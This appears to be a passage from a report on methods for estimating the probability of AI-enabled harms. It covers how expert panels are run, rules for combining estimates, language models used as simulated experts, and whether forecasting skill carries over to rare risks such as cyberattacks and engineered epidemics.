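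The experts still disagreed considerably at the end. The average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, with a 95% interval from 15.1% to 27.5%. Such an interval can be fairly narrow even when experts disagree widely, because it describes uncertainty about the average and shrinks as more people answer. If all 84 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk answered, an interval this wide implies that their estimates had a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. A panel in which one expert in five said 80% and the rest said 5% would produce similar figures, with an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 30 points, and its median would be 5%.

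The organisers say that disagreement about severity was greatest over how much probability to give to catastrophe. They set no consensus threshold for those estimates. For vulnerability and responsibility, they required at least 90% of ratings to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale. They also required a minimum share of ratings to be exactly on the median, stated as 60% in the main text and 50% in a supplement. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

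The panel's membership may matter more than the three rounds of feedback. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the organisers could track, 163 took part, and others nominated themselves. Participants rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about. The organisers acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts, and the feedback would not correct that.

### Taking the highest estimate

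Teams using PRA for AI follow a procedure that Wisakanto and colleagues adapted from Delphi. Assessors first estimate the severity and likelihood of each scenario independently. Where their answers differ significantly, they compare their assumptions and look for routes to harm that some of them missed. They don't have to reach full agreement. The team then adopts the highest remaining estimate because, according to Wisakanto and colleagues, this prevents underestimation.

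Using the highest estimate makes it less likely that the group will underestimate the probability of harm, but it usually produces an overestimate. Suppose five equally good assessors make independent errors that are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The highest of their estimates will be above the true probability 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). Its average error on that scale will be 1.163 standard deviations, which makes it too high by a factor of about 15 (10^1.163).

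| Number of assessors | Average excess of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times |
| 3 | 7 times |
| 5 | 15 times |
| 10 | 35 times |

If the true chance of the $200 million attack were 0.5%, a team of five would typically report about 7%. This would move the attack from LL-6 to LL-7 and from risk level 4 to 5. The result also depends on the size of the team. A developer who wanted a lower estimate could appoint fewer assessors, and two developers with equally dangerous models could report different risks because one has a bigger safety department.

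The overshoot is smaller if discussion has already removed some of the errors. With a standard deviation of a factor of about three, five assessors would overshoot by a factor of about four.

The rule might still be sensible if whole teams tend to underestimate risk, for example because nobody has thought of the route an attacker will use. In the same model, taking the highest of five estimates gives a smaller mean squared error (in factors of ten) than averaging them only if the team as a whole is too low by a factor of about five or more. Wisakanto and colleagues offer no evidence of a bias that large, but nobody has ruled it out.

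A better way to be cautious is probably to report the most accurate estimate available and apply the safety margin afterwards. For instance, a developer could decide to treat any risk above 0.5% as if it were above 5%. Everyone could then see how large the margin was, and it would not grow with the size of the team.

### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

In the adversarial collaboration on existential risk, the median concerned participant ended at 20% and the median sceptic at 0.12%. The ordinary mean of these two is about 10%. Taking their median instead gives the same result, because the median of two numbers is their mean.

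The geometric mean of odds works differently. The organiser converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the root (a square root for two assessors, a fifth root for five) and converts the result back:

odds = √(0.25 × 0.0012014) = 0.0173

probability = 0.0173 / 1.0173 = 1.7%

More assessors make it clearer how each rule treats extreme answers. Suppose five people answer the $200 million question with 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and then one of them revises his estimate.

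| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 5.3% | 1% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 5.3% | 1% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Highest rises from 20% to 60% | 13.3% | 1% | 2.0% | 60% |

The mean is sensitive to high estimates but changes little in response to low ones. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both, so a single person who writes "one in a million" to express mild doubt can cut the panel's estimate by almost three-quarters. An answer of 0% would reduce it to zero, whatever everyone else said. The median did not change in either case, but it can jump if a panel has two camps of nearly equal size and one person switches sides.

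Each rule makes sense under different assumptions. The mean is correct if one assessor is right about how the world works and each is equally likely to be the one. If the concerned participants and the sceptics each have a 50% chance of being right, the probability is about 10%. The geometric mean of odds suits assessors who are all trying to estimate the same thing and whose errors, measured in factors of ten, are equally likely to be high or low. The median needs only the weaker assumption that estimates are as likely to be above the truth as below it.

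The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after the estimates are combined. Suppose the new evidence is 20 times as likely if the harm is coming as if it isn't. If the two camps update first, they move from 20% and 0.12% to 83% and 2.3%, and their arithmetic mean is 43%. If the organiser takes the arithmetic mean first and then updates it, the result is 69%. With the geometric mean of odds, the result is 26% in either order. Someone who accepts the arithmetic mean's assumption can reasonably reply that the evidence should also change how much weight each camp deserves.

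On ordinary forecasting questions, the geometric mean of odds has usually been an accurate way to combine estimates. Jaime Sevilla (2021) reports in *When Pooling Forecasts, Use the Geometric Mean of Odds* that it was more accurate than the mean or the median on resolved Metaculus questions. Some forecasters also move the combined estimate further from 50%, reasoning that each person knows only part of the evidence.

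Pushing a combined estimate away from 50% can backfire for rare harms. For example, two assessors might both start from a 1% chance of an attack. Each then learns a different fact that favours an attack by 5 to 1, so each estimates 4.8%. Someone who knew both facts would estimate 20%, but pushing the combined 4.8% away from 50% by squaring the odds lowers it to 0.25%. If both assessors had instead read the same report, 4.8% would have been right without any adjustment. The assessors' estimates are the same in both cases, so a formula can't distinguish them, and the organiser has to ask what each estimate is based on.

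Organisers can also give some experts more weight without using test questions, but the easy methods are unreliable. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* warns that letting experts rate their own expertise rewards overconfidence, and that women have rated their expertise lower than men have. Reputation seems to be no better, since Mark Burgman and colleagues found in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011) that the experts whom peers regarded most highly were not reliably the most accurate.

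### When a decision-maker should see the spread

The choice of formula can determine whether a developer releases a model. Suppose the 20% and 0.12% were two camps' answers to the $200 million question, and the developer would hold back a model if the chance of the attack were above 5%. It would hold the model back if it used the mean and release it if it used the geometric mean of odds. In that case, the developer's managers should see both camps' estimates and reasons, because otherwise whoever chose the formula has made the decision for them. A single number would be enough if all the estimates were on the same side of 5%.

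Managers who want to minimise expected losses have some reason to prefer the mean when they can't tell which camp is right. The expected loss from a $200 million attack is $20 million at 10% and $3.4 million at 1.7%. If each camp is equally likely to be right, $20 million is the correct figure, because the average loss is proportional to the average probability. Anyone who uses the smaller figure is in effect assuming that the sceptics are more likely to be right.

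The spread of estimates can also show what to investigate next. If two camps disagree about whether criminals lack programmers, a trial or police data might settle the matter. Readers of a report that gives only "5%" can't see that there is a disagreement to settle, because the report looks the same as one from a panel in which everybody said 5%.

### Language models as stand-in experts

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where participants discussed expert judgement as one source of data for AI risk models. Jackson and colleagues consider it viable, but say that it takes a lot of time and money, is vulnerable to mental biases, and usually needs an experienced facilitator. They also say that experts struggle to give informed answers without earlier data to calibrate on, and that nobody has a principled way to combine expert judgements with test results and incident reports.

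Another reason to look for substitutes, according to Murray and colleagues, is that few people understand both AI and a particular field of risk. SaferAI therefore used language models as simulated experts in eight of its nine cybercrime scenarios. Its main check on the models was the ninth scenario, on ransomware, where their estimates were close to people's for probabilities but not for all quantities.

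Even a perfect match would have shown only that the models give the same estimates as people. SaferAI also had human answers for just one of the nine scenarios, which is a small basis for trusting the models on the other eight.

Adding more simulated experts doesn't add much information if they all come from one model. Suppose the correlation between their errors is 0.8 (an invented figure). The variance of the average of ten answers, as a share of the variance of one, is then

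0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82

Ten simulated experts are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth 1.25. Using different developers' models may help a little, but their training texts overlap.

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of 12 language models on 31 ordinary questions and could not distinguish their accuracy from that of 925 human forecasters. With so few questions, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The models also leaned towards "yes", which would be a serious fault in an assessor of rare harms.

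Later models improved quickly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its ongoing test of forecasting accuracy. Superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model had 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026. Much more capable models have come out since then, so the gap on such questions may already have closed.

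For now, a simulated expert is probably most useful as an addition to a human panel. It can list routes to harm before the discussion starts, or argue for whichever estimate nobody is defending. The organiser should collect the panellists' own estimates first and record how much these change after the panellists read the simulated expert's answer, in case they all shift towards it.

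## Whether skill on checkable questions carries over to rare harms

Organisers who train assessors, recruit superforecasters or weight experts by test questions all rely on some version of the same argument:

1. Some people have shown real accuracy on questions that have resolved.
2. Estimating the likelihood of a rare harm draws on the same skill.
3. These people's estimates of rare harms therefore deserve more weight than other people's.

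It matters a lot whether forecasting skill carries over to rare harms, because the people with the best records don't always agree with the people who know the subject best. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about an eighth of the experts' estimate.

### How good the records are

Superforecasters are clearly better than ordinary forecasters at tournament questions. A 2015 study, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), found that they could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably at 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could at 60. The same article reports that in September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports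 that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

It is much less clear that good forecasters beat specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few studies of the question, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. The paper also corrects the popular claim that superforecasters outperformed intelligence analysts by 30%. That comparison used the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts, so it is little evidence of how individuals compare.

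### Thirty-eight resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

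However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. Medians may also be safer than averages for estimates of quantities. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, warns that experts' errors include such extreme values that an average may never stabilize, however many experts contribute.

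The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. On the $200 million question, the no-change rule would answer 0% every year. It would have a perfect record until the first such attack, then receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. A test made up mostly of questions about events that did not happen can't distinguish someone who understands why an attack is unlikely from someone who assumes nothing will happen.

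AI progress was the big exception to the lack of change. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual results on three benchmarks (competition mathematics, exam questions and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
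| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single surprise, which would be evidence of about 3 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1.

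The experts were also further off about green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists may expect more progress in their own fields than outsiders do, which happened to be right for AI but wrong for carbon capture.

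### What a correlation of zero means

The institute also checked whether people who were more accurate on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament therefore supports neither the argument that worries about AI can be dismissed because better forecasters are less worried, nor the reverse.

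The finding leaves open whether forecasting skill helps with long-run risks, partly because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. Suppose, for illustration, that only a quarter of the variation in participants' scores reflects lasting skill. The observed correlation would then be half the true one (√0.25 = 0.5), so a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. With all 169 participants, the 95% interval around an observed correlation of zero runs from about −0.15 to 0.15, so in this example even a result of zero would not rule out a true correlation of 0.3.

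A more basic problem is that the correlation measures whether skilled forecasters give higher or lower estimates, not whether their estimates are closer to the truth. If the true risk is 1%, two skilled forecasters might answer 0.5% and 2%, and two unskilled ones 0.02% and 50%. Both pairs average 1% on a logarithmic scale, so skill has no correlation with the estimates on that scale, even though the skilled pair are far more accurate.

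Checking whether accurate forecasters give more similar estimates would be more informative. It would still be only weak evidence, since they could share a mistake about the long run.

### Forecasts of what models can do

Forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked within a year or two, and recent ones have a mixed record. In a public survey on AI progress in 2025, the median forecasts were about right for two benchmarks and fairly close for two more, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* But the median was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used in its pilot. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents reasoned from how hard they expected the puzzles to be instead of extending the existing trend.

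The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the forecasters underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. One respondent, who published a self-assessment on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had made forecasts that were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. A forecaster can predict what models will be able to do and still misjudge how people will use them.

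The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger and more regular exercise, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveys computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and the public every month. In its report on the fourth round, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is the same mistake as in 2022, even though these experts had seen three more years of rapid improvement.

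Some of the panel's questions will take much longer to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the eighth round repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040 from the first round, in summer 2025. Repeating the question shows whether people have changed their minds, but not whether their new answers are better.

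### Capability errors and harm errors

Two studies of biological risk each asked their participants about both AI capabilities and harm. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

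Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The forecasts for the laboratory trial with novices were wrong in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, break down the predictions of the 77 forecasters by group:

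| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 40% | 30% |
| Median superforecaster | 16% | 8% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Biosecurity experts came in between. The virologists knew the most about the work and made the largest errors, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

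Experts in these fields expected models to pass a demanding written test much later than they did, and expected novices to get much more practical help from models than they got. Correcting both forecasts for "underestimating AI" would have improved the first and made the second worse.

Neither result shows whether the estimates of harm were any good. An assessor also needs to know how much a given capability raises the risk, and the available estimates of that are hard to reconcile:

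| Assumed capability | Harm | Yearly chance before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Models match top virologists on a written test | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% to 1.5% |
| Half of non-experts can make influenza virus with AI | The same | 0.3% to 1.25% |
| 25% of novices with AI complete the core laboratory tasks, and 5% without it | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% to 0.7% |
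| The share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza rises by 10 percentage points | Epidemic caused by a lone terrorist | 0.1% to 0.6% |

The last row comes from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which used historical cases, reference classes and expert judgement. Its reviewers gave similar median estimates, but nobody has measured the quantity they were estimating.

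In the first two rows, the median expert gave a slightly lower risk for letting half of all non-experts make influenza virus than for passing a written test, even though the first seems far more dangerous. The difference could be noise, or experts may have treated success on the test as a sign of much broader abilities. Either explanation is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures.

Models reached the required test score in spring 2025, so people who accepted the 1.5% estimate should have raised their forecasts about fivefold. Later that year, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey still gave a 0.3% chance of a similar outbreak in 2028. These forecasters were not the same people as the first panel, and some may not have known about the test result. If they did know, either the first panel overestimated how much the capability mattered or the second group underestimated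 it, and it is too early to tell which from outcomes.

The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. In the scenario where half of non-experts can make influenza virus, their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies stopped people from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. This estimate also has no outcome to check it against.

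Parry and colleagues compared accuracy on the trial with estimates of harm. Among all the forecasters, the median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak was 0.3%, and the middle half of estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median was 0.18%, and the middle half ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of about 73. The accurate forecasters agreed somewhat more closely, as we might expect if skill carries over, but 15 people are too few to establish that. Two-thirds of them were also superforecasters, whose estimates may be similar because of shared habits rather than skill.

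Learning the trial's result changed the estimates of harm only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median forecast for the AI group had been too high by a factor of five, but the median estimate of outbreak risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most of the uncertainty presumably lies in how many people would attempt an attack and whether a pathogen would spread. The estimates also moved closer together in the second survey, but participants had by then seen one another's forecasts as well as the result.

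### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

A much older experiment offers rare evidence on long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022 (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, 2023).

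Specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 on nuclear weapons, compared with 0.057 for the others (lower is better). Both groups were well calibrated, and the specialists' advantage came mostly from discrimination. They also beat a rule that gave every country the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. Errors on borders also grew 2.5 times as fast with time as errors on nuclear weapons.

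These results support a limited form of carry-over. Expertise on nuclear weapons that helped over shorter periods still helped over 25 years, but expertise on border disputes did not help even over five. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. The sample was small. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and there were only three new nuclear powers.

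The experiment also cannot show whether anyone could tell 1% from 0.1%. Forecasters chose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and were told to round down to zero if the probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero.

In 1997, the forecasters also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. If the yearly risk is constant, the ten-year estimate determines all the others, which gives a check on consistency:

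| Period | Specialists | Implied by their 10-year answer | Others | Implied by their 10-year answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | – | 13% | – |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' average answers very closely matched a constant yearly risk of about 0.5%. The others' did not, though they might have expected the danger to decline.

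Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the specialists had the better Brier score, 0.01 compared with 0.06. But whichever group gave lower estimates would have scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73. Likewise, on the $200 million question, each year without such a harm will make the assessors with the lowest estimates look like the best forecasters.

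### How much extra weight a record deserves

Even if skill carries over, other errors can make it matter less. Suppose a proven forecaster is typically off by a factor of about three on checkable questions, or half a step on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and an untested assessor by a factor of ten, or one step. If their errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, the most accurate combination weights each person's estimate by one over the square of their typical error in steps. The weights are then 1/0.25 = 4 and 1/1 = 1, so the proven forecaster gets 80% of the total.

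Suppose that a harm question adds an independent error of one step to both people's estimates, because neither knows what criminals will do. Their squared errors become 1.25 and 2, and the proven forecaster's share of the weight falls to 62%. If the proven forecaster says 0.5% on the $200 million question and the other says 5%, the combined estimate (averaged in logarithms) rises from 0.8% to 1.2%. With equal weights it would be 1.6%. These invented figures illustrate why a good record can justify some extra weight but not ignoring everyone else. Changing the weights would not correct an error that both people share.

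A forecaster's record may also depend very little on how well they predict rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. Someone who knows only these frequencies gets a Brier score of about 0.149. Perfect knowledge of every rare event would improve this only to 0.125, while perfect knowledge of the other 50 would improve it to 0.024. The top scorers on such a test are therefore likely to be people who are good at ordinary questions.

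Counting how often someone was right is even less useful. If one event in a thousand happens, a person who always says "no" is right 99.9% of the time. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) shows mathematically that as events become rarer, this kind of measure stops reflecting whether the forecaster can detect them. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) adds that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments whose events had different frequencies. Organisers comparing assessors should therefore give them all the same questions, including plenty about uncommon events.

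### Substitutes for outcomes

When outcomes will come too late to reward forecasters for accuracy, an organiser can use reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Forecasters earn more the better they predict the median estimate of another group of skilled forecasters. If the other group is trying to find the truth, the easiest way to predict its answer should be to look for the truth too. On questions with known outcomes, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for accuracy itself. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions.

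The rule's weakness is that it rewards agreement. An assessor with good reasons to put the $200 million attack at 10%, but who expects the other group to say 1%, earns more by writing 1%. Language models would probably do very well under this rule. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, their estimates had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question. Newer models also agreed with one another more closely than older ones.

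Conditional questions use an early event as a substitute for a later one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* called for tournaments on extreme risks that would still hold forecasters to account for their short-term accuracy, and the search for "cruxes" due to resolve by 2030 was one attempt to connect short-term questions to those risks. But the early event checks only part of the forecast. When o3 matched the virologists, the result showed that the experts had been wrong about timing, but it did not test whether 1.5% was the right estimate of the risk once a model had done so.

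A real correlation between two events can also mislead decision-makers. Large attacks might be more common in years when a model passes a hacking test only because more investment in AI leads to both. Withholding the model would then not prevent the attacks. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) describes this as a known flaw in conditional forecasting. It also reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI forecasters significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, so skill does not carry over completely even between two kinds of forecast.

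Hindcasting means forecasting past events using only what people knew at the time. It produces many outcomes quickly, and it suits language models because a developer can rerun the same model on old information, while a person cannot forget what happened. However, it is hard to keep the answers out of the information the model sees. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews a test on 177 past questions in which a language model beat a crowd of human forecasters only after its probabilities were adjusted, and the same adjustment was not applied to the crowd's. Search results with wrong dates may also have revealed some answers, and an informal attempt to repeat the result on different questions failed.

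The choice of questions can also bias estimates of rare harms. An organiser who builds a hindcast from famous cyberattacks will include far too many successful ones, and a model trained on those questions will overestimate the risk. The set needs to include the many attacks that failed, which are much harder to find.

### Methods built for very small probabilities

Recent research on low probabilities has made the most progress where researchers can eventually check the answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses a problem that developers face before every release. A test of a few hundred requests might produce no dangerous answers, but the public will send millions of requests. The method measures how likely each test request is to produce the dangerous answer, estimates how quickly requests become rarer as that probability rises, and extends the pattern to the larger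 number of requests. The researchers can then compare the forecast with results on requests they had held back.

The method forecast how often requests would exceed a given danger level. With test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, its average error was 0.76 to 0.84 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 3.31 to 4.04 for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. The first method could also forecast how often especially bad requests would occur even when none had appeared in testing, much as astronomers can estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from small ones.

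*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with outputs with probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which are too rare to find by random sampling. Its method splits the rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a computer might find the tenth of inputs that come closest to producing the output, then the closest tenth of those, and so on. Nine such steps reach one in a billion (0.1⁹). This is decomposition again, but the computer measures each conditional probability instead of a person guessing it.

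The same work introduces a family of scoring rules for very small probabilities, which take into account that an underestimate can miss a real danger and an overestimate can waste an auditor's time. *Who has the best probabilities?* describes a simpler rule, intended for cases like earthquakes, that also treats events and non-events differently. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of q scores

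1 − q if it does not happen

1 − q + ln q if it does

Higher scores are better, and assessors get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true probability is 1%, reporting 0.1% lowers the expected score by 0.014, and reporting 10% lowers it by 0.067. For probabilities this small, the results are almost the same as with the ordinary logarithmic score, so the new rule wouldn't reduce the number of trials an organiser needs.

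Work on people's judgements of small probabilities is less advanced. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming projects. Meanwhile, an assessor answering the $200 million question could use the methods for language models to estimate how often a model will write working attack code despite its safeguards. The assessor would still have to use crime data and judgement to estimate how many criminals will ask for that code and how much damage they could do with it.
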